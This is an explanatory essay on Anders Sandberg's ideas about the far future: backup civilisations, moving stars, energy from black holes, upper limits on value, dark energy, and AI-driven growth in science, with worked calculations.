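Mixing fragile and sturdy societies in a dataset can hide a rise in risk with age but can't create one. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence against ageing, and a rising curve is better evidence for it. Mixing might also explain why the risk in Scheffer's data stops rising after two centuries. Premodern states probably did become more fragile for a while, but we can infer much less about civilisations from the data.

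### Backup civilisations

Whether civilisations grow more fragile with age makes little difference to a project that takes a billion years. A single civilisation with a half-life of 198 years would have practically no chance of finishing, even if its hazard rate did not rise with age, because a billion years is about five million half-lives. Its hazard rate would have to be about five million times lower to give it an even chance.

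The dispute does matter for choosing a remedy. If institutions age, it might help to replace them before they get old. Bad luck is harder to prevent, and Sandberg joked about a Dyson sphere covered in rabbits' feet and horseshoes. His serious proposal was to have backup civilisations. If one crashes, the others "shake their heads, pick up the pieces, and resettle that part of space".

Suppose each civilisation fails at a rate $\mu$ and founds new ones at a higher rate $\beta$. Let $q$ be the chance that a civilisation and all its successors eventually die out. The next thing to happen is either that it fails, with probability $\mu/(\mu+\beta)$, or that it founds a second civilisation, in which case both lines have to die out separately:

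$$q = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\beta} + \frac{\beta}{\mu+\beta}\,q^2.$$

The solutions are $q = 1$ and $q = \mu/\beta$, and the second applies when $\beta$ is larger than $\mu$. If there are $n$ civilisations at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is $(\mu/\beta)^n$. With ten civilisations and $\mu/\beta = 1/2$, that chance is 1 in 1,024. At Harper's rate of failure, each civilisation would only have to found a new one about every 143 years to reach that ratio.

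Much slower growth than this can also work. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, showed that there is some chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time. If each copy has an even chance of failing in a given period, $2\ln t$ copies are enough, or about 28 after a million periods. The chance of losing all the copies in the same period falls so quickly that, added up over all future periods, it stays finite.

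These figures assume that the civilisations fail independently. If there is also a one per cent chance that a single cause destroys them all, the risk for ten civilisations rises from 0.1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and adding ten more would only lower it to 1.0 per cent. An unmeasured weakness shared by all the civilisations would also raise the risk. If $\mu/\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, but is the same for all ten, the chance of losing them all is about 17 per cent. Sandberg acknowledged in the 2017 post that correlated risks could invalidate such an analysis.

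Two recent arguments suggest that shared causes are becoming more important on Earth. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that states grew out of domination by a few, and that the inequality they produce eventually makes them fragile. He thinks ordinary people were often better off after a collapse. People could do a lot without a state. *The people's history of collapse* gives the example of Göbekli Tepe, a huge temple-like structure that hunter-gatherers built. But Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because states now depend on each other and some have nuclear weapons. In the past, a failed state usually had neighbours that were still working.

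Robin Hanson, the economist behind the grabby aliens model, is more worried about culture. There used to be many separate cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to lose out to others. He argues that they have largely merged into one global culture, which is rich and peaceful enough to drift a long way in a bad direction before anything corrects it. His main example is falling birth rates. If the decline continues, he expects small, isolated groups with many children, such as the Amish, to inherit the world. Historical survival curves can't test this idea because they group states by age, and Hanson's risk depends on the date. A young country that shares the global culture would be in as much danger as an old one.

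If Hanson is right, spreading one culture across many planets would provide fewer backups than it seems. The civilisations would need different values and institutions, and enough distance between them that one collapse doesn't bring down the rest. But they would also need to be close enough to resettle each other's ruins, which may let them conquer each other. If they are meant to finish moving the same galaxy, they must all keep that goal for a billion years.

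## How good the future could be

A civilisation could use a billion years in very different ways, depending on what it wants. In one of the futures Sandberg sketched for 80,000 Hours, people turn half of the Earth into wilderness, live in comfort on the other half, and settle other stars and then other galaxies. Some settlers stay close enough together that the expansion of the universe can't separate them, while others go as far away as they can so that someone survives any disaster. In *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Sandberg estimated that there would be room for at least 10 trillion people in the solar system, $10^{29}$ in the Milky Way and $10^{38}$ across other galaxies.

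In another future, which takes up almost no room, people copy their minds into software and run them on solar power from part of the Sahara. A brain uses about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use 160 gigawatts. If desert panels average 50 watts per square metre over day and night, they would need to cover 3,200 square kilometres, a square 57 kilometres on a side. Even if the computers used 1,000 times as much power as brains, the panels would cover only about a third of the desert. Sandberg doubts that this future would last, because sooner or later someone would want to explore the material world their grandfather used to talk about.

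He also thinks the most important values may not have been discovered yet. Pleasure and pain may have appeared with early animals, and a sense of justice only much later. If new kinds of minds bring new kinds of value, the next kind of value might matter more than all the earlier ones combined. In that case, he said, we are like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the highest good.

### Moving stars

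Over some $10^{20}$ years, close encounters between stars will throw many of them out of the Milky Way and drop others into its central black hole. To prevent this, someone would have to steer the stars. The simplest engine Sandberg considers is half a shell of aluminium foil, which reflects a star's light so that all of it leaves through the open side. Light of power $L$ carries momentum away at a rate of $L/c$, but it spreads over a hemisphere, so on average only half of this pushes along the axis. For the Sun the force is

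$$F = \frac{L}{2c} = \frac{3.8\times10^{26}\ \text{W}}{2\times 3.0\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s}} \approx 6.4\times10^{17}\ \text{N}.$$

Dividing this force by the Sun's mass of $2.0\times10^{30}$ kilograms gives an acceleration of $3.2\times10^{-13}$ metres per second squared, which adds about 10 metres per second to the Sun's speed in a million years.

Wiblin asked why the foil wouldn't fly away. The star's gravity holds it back, and the foil's gravity pulls the star along. Light pressure and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so foil of the right weight, about 1.5 grams per square metre, hovers at any distance. That is roughly a thirtieth of the weight of kitchen foil. A half-shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would have less mass than the asteroid Vesta.

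Ten metres per second is only the speed of a sprinter, but after a million years the Sun would be about 1,000 AU from where it would otherwise have been, and after ten million years 1.7 light years. That is enough to arrange a close pass with another star, which would change the Sun's velocity much more. If two Sun-like stars approach each other at 30 kilometres per second on paths about 2 AU apart, each star's velocity changes by about 21 kilometres per second. Sandberg thinks a long series of such passes could rearrange the galaxy in a few hundred million years. But the two stars in such a pass would come within 1 AU of each other, so a planet like the Earth would probably not keep its orbit.

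He would also like to manage the collision with the Andromeda galaxy, which he expected in about 5 billion years. Ideally, each star would pair up with a star from the other galaxy, and the pairs would store the energy of the collision for later use. Astronomers have since become less sure that there will be a collision. In *Apocalypse When?* (2024), Sawala, Delhomelle and colleagues simulated the galaxies' orbits 50,000 times, varying the measured values within their margins of error. In nearly half of the runs, the galaxies did not merge within the next 10 billion years.

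Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System* with a corrected measurement of Andromeda's sideways motion, about 47 kilometres per second instead of 76. The chance of a merger rose to 90 per cent, with a median time of 6.5 billion years. Errors in that measurement still allow a chance anywhere from 65 to 100 per cent. The collision Sandberg described is therefore likely again, but probably later than he said.

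Foil mirrors would do little to change the outcome. If all the Milky Way's light pushed in one direction for 5 billion years, the galaxy's speed would change by only a little over 1 kilometre per second, because most of its mass is dark matter. The uncertainty in Andromeda's sideways speed is 24 kilometres per second.

### Energy after the stars

Stars will go on shining for perhaps 10 to 100 trillion years. After that, Sandberg would get most of his energy from black holes. Matter around a black hole forms a disc, and friction heats the disc, which radiates energy as the matter spirals inwards. A large Dyson sphere could collect this radiation. Once the matter passes the last stable orbit, it falls in without releasing much more. If that orbit has radius $r$, in units of $GM/c^2$ for a black hole of mass $M$, the share of the matter's mass-energy released by then is

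$$\eta = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{2}{3r}}.$$

A black hole that doesn't spin has $r = 6$, which gives 5.7 per cent. Spin allows stable orbits closer in, down to $r = 1$ at the theoretical maximum, which gives 42 per cent. Sandberg's figure of "almost up to 40%" is about right as a limit. A natural disc would probably not get much above 30 per cent, though, because some of its radiation falls into the black hole and slows the hole's spin.

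Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A process that released 40 per cent would get as much energy from a tonne of any matter, including old cars and burnt-out stars, as fusion gets from 57 tonnes of hydrogen. Sandberg thinks this could keep a civilisation going until protons decay, which nobody has ever observed and which he puts at more than $10^{36}$ years from now.

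### An upper limit on value

The philosopher William MacAskill once said in a talk that economic growth must eventually end. Sandberg started calculating in the audience, David Manheim joined in on Twitter from the back of the room, and by the coffee break they had the idea for a paper. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) calculate that growth of 2 per cent a year would multiply the world economy by $10^{860}$ in 100,000 years. In that time, people could at best settle the Milky Way. Even if they turned its entire mass into $4\times10^{40}$ humans, each producing as much as the whole world does today, growth would have averaged only 0.1 per cent a year.

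This limits what people can make, but the value of the Mona Lisa has little to do with its atoms. People might go on valuing the same world more and more, so the paper also needs an argument about the act of valuing.

To value one thing above another is to be ready to choose it, so valuing requires comparison. Anyone who compares two options has to represent them in a brain or a computer, using physical states that differ. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ states and can tell apart at most that many levels of value. Physics also limits the number of bits. A sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most

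$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Sandberg and Manheim put this at about $10^{122}$ bits for the whole reachable universe. The best outcome that anyone could choose is therefore a finite number of steps better than the worst.

A single step might still be infinitely large. Many people would say that no number of bananas is worth a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a finite world can't contain enough bananas for this to require an infinite number. Suppose that any amount of A beats any amount of B, that B beats C in the same way, and that at most $M$ of each can exist. With $N_A$, $N_B$ and $N_C$ of them, the score

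$$U = N_C + (M+1)N_B + (M+1)^2N_A$$

ranks all outcomes in the right order. If $M = 10$, one A scores 121, while ten Bs and ten Cs together score 120. The paper actually uses $M^2+1$ as the weight for A, which is too small, since one A would then score only 101 and lose. The mistake is easy to fix and doesn't affect the argument.

Gambles are harder to handle. Someone who puts A above everything else would take any chance of getting it, however small, but with finite scores a small enough chance isn't worth taking. The paper therefore tries to rule out extremely small probabilities. It imagines a man who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a $10^{-100}$ chance of $100 billion, and argues that no feasible evidence could convince him that he had won. But any particular sequence of 333 coin tosses has about that chance of coming up, and anyone who watches the tosses will believe the result. The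 paper's formal cut-off is far lower, at one divided by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, and no series of coin tosses could produce a sequence that improbable. Ruling out small probabilities is still the weakest step, because people can care about an outcome even if they would never find out that it had happened.

Sandberg told Wiblin that the paper's argument doesn't apply to value that no mind represents. A thermometer with 100 marks limits how precisely people can read the temperature, but not how hot things can get. If pleasure is good whether or not anyone compares it with anything, the argument limits the choices people can make about pleasure and leaves open how good it can be. Still, only finitely many beings could feel it, so the total could be infinite only if at least one of them felt infinite pleasure.

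### What dark energy has to do with it

The limit also depends on dark energy, which is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Cosmologists describe it by $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If $w$ stays below $-1/3$, the expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, and the reachable matter is finite. Constant dark energy has $w = -1$. If $w$ is lower than that, the universe could end in a Big Rip, in which the expansion tears even atoms apart. Sandberg said in 2023 that measurements put $w$ almost exactly at $-1$. Most data did agree with this before 2024, according to *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (2026).

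The case for constant dark energy has weakened since then. In 2025, galaxy data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, combined with data on supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, disagreed with it by up to 4.2 standard deviations. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. Updated supernova data have reduced the disagreement to between 3.2 and 3.4, according to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026). Without supernova data, *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) gives 3.1, but *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) gives only about 2.

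*Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to conflicting measurements of how much matter there is, so some of it may not be about dark energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported in November that the final results of another big galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory either. The expansion is still speeding up, as Lea reported in June in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026).

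The usual way to test whether $w$ changes is to fit the formula $w = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today. The data favour $w_0 > -1$ and a negative $w_a$, so $w$ rises as the universe grows. If the formula held forever, $w$ would eventually pass $-1/3$, and there would be no limit to how much matter people could reach. The formula is only a fit to the past, so there is no good reason to trust it that far. Still, Sandberg and Manheim wrote that there was no evidence for or against a changing $w$, and now there is some evidence for it. Infinite value would also require matter and computation to last forever, which they consider very unlikely.

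### Whether improvement has to end

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and the late Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, made a bet about whether technological progress will have ended by the time we meet aliens. Ord thought it would have, while Eckersley thought people could keep combining things in new ways. By Hanson's estimate of when we might meet grabby aliens, the bet won't be settled for at least 200 million years.

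For narrow problems, Ord is probably right. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light (Sandberg said a third), so a better cable could make them at most one and a half times as fast. But many designs have no such simple limit, and each extra bit in a design's description doubles the number of possibilities. Sandberg and Manheim cite an estimate that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ operations so far, or about $2^{399}$. Even that wouldn't be enough to check every design that can be described in 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text.

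Engineers avoid most of this search when they have a good theory. They also need to know what they want. A light sail pushed by a laser may be the best starship for speed, but a generation ship is better for carrying people. Sandberg once worked out an efficient cooling system for a Dyson sphere and found that it needed 27 Jupiter masses of hydrogen, which the solar system doesn't have. People could therefore keep finding improvements for as long as they exist, even though the number of possible designs is finite. If such improvements count, Eckersley should win the bet. But Sandberg told Hear This Idea that the bet was about fundamentally new technologies, which gives Ord a much better chance.

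### Hedging between values

Sandberg wouldn't use the whole universe for one value, because he thinks we are too uncertain about ethics. One galaxy cluster could run endless copies of the happiest mind anyone has found, which he imagines as a mouse discovering a piece of cheese. Other clusters could have pleasant villages, or vast minds thinking deep thoughts. One of these uses might be the right one, and cosmic expansion would stop the clusters from interfering with each other.

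Many people don't want to move galaxies. They would rather live in something like a Cotswold village, playing cricket and having tea with the vicar. Sandberg thinks this is close to what most people mean by a good life. He wants such humble futures to exist beside the grand ones, perhaps with an agreement to keep megastructures out of the village's night sky. But he doesn't think a trillion similar villages would be much better than a few. He values diversity for its own sake, although he admits there is no good way to measure it.

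Sandberg's example of how this could work is the Amish, who live humbly within a much less humble society, the United States, and are protected by its laws. The example is reassuring only if the larger society keeps wanting to protect the smaller one, because a village couldn't enforce an agreement against neighbours with a Dyson sphere.

Hedging works less well for people who care most about preventing suffering. Settlers who cover millions of planets with jungle would also create enormous numbers of animals that starve or get eaten. Leaving another galaxy cluster empty doesn't make up for that. Sandberg mentioned a possible compromise of expanding just enough to reduce the risk of extinction. This might not take much. If backup civilisations fail independently and found new ones twice as fast as they fail, twenty of them have about a one in a million chance of all dying out. Thousands more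 would barely lower that risk, but they would increase the suffering.

A single power in control of everyone could enforce such a compromise and stop anyone from setting off a disaster that ends the galaxy. Sandberg thinks this might be worth some loss of autonomy. But he worries that if the power's values were even slightly wrong, humanity could lose most of the future's potential value, and nobody would be outside its control to correct the mistake.

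### Superintelligence and AI scientists

Wiblin asked how much of this value would disappear if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. Sandberg thought surprisingly little would. Robots that take asteroids apart, copy themselves and build Dyson spheres might not need even human-level intelligence, since many animals build complicated things without it. The exception is value that only a superintelligence could discover or create, which could be very large if Sandberg is right that undiscovered values may matter more than all the known ones.

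AI could also change how quickly science advances. Sandberg described a feedback loop in which science helps people build AI scientists, who then do more science. He gave no equation, but a simple version is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = kS^p,$$

where $S$ is the amount of scientific knowledge and $k$ sets the speed. The exponent $p$ combines two things that Sandberg considers independent. If the ability to do research grows as $S^a$ and the difficulty of new discoveries as $S^b$, then $p = a - b$. When $p = 1$, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. When $p$ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. When $p$ is smaller, each doubling takes longer. The table shows how much knowledge would grow from a starting value of 1 if it initially grew by 2 per cent a year.

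| $p$ | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | infinite |
| 2 | 1.7 | infinite | infinite |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model has to fail at some point. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that fundamental physical limits are too far from the current economy to stop explosive growth early on.

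Wiblin suggested that science has slowed down because people have already solved the problems that suit human minds. Sandberg replied that this would soon be testable. Even a crude AI scientist would provide evidence for the idea if it thought differently enough from us to solve a problem we can't.

AI has now more or less done that in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians without AI had failed to prove since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

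Sandberg also expected that people might need other AIs to explain such discoveries to them. The proof came as 17 million lines of code for a proof checker, far too much for anyone to read, though a 76,000-line version followed within a week. Other discoveries need less explaining. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that a counterexample to another famous conjecture, found with AI, was extremely quick to verify.

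These results give little evidence about whether $p$ is greater than 1. They show how capable AI has become, but $p$ depends on whether each advance speeds up the next one, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't obviously help anyone build a better AI. Mathematics is also easier to automate than most sciences, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. Even 20 years of data might not be enough, since the totals in the table are still within a fifth of each other after 20 years. A series of ever-faster doublings in scientific knowledge, including in fields that depend on laboratories, would be better evidence.
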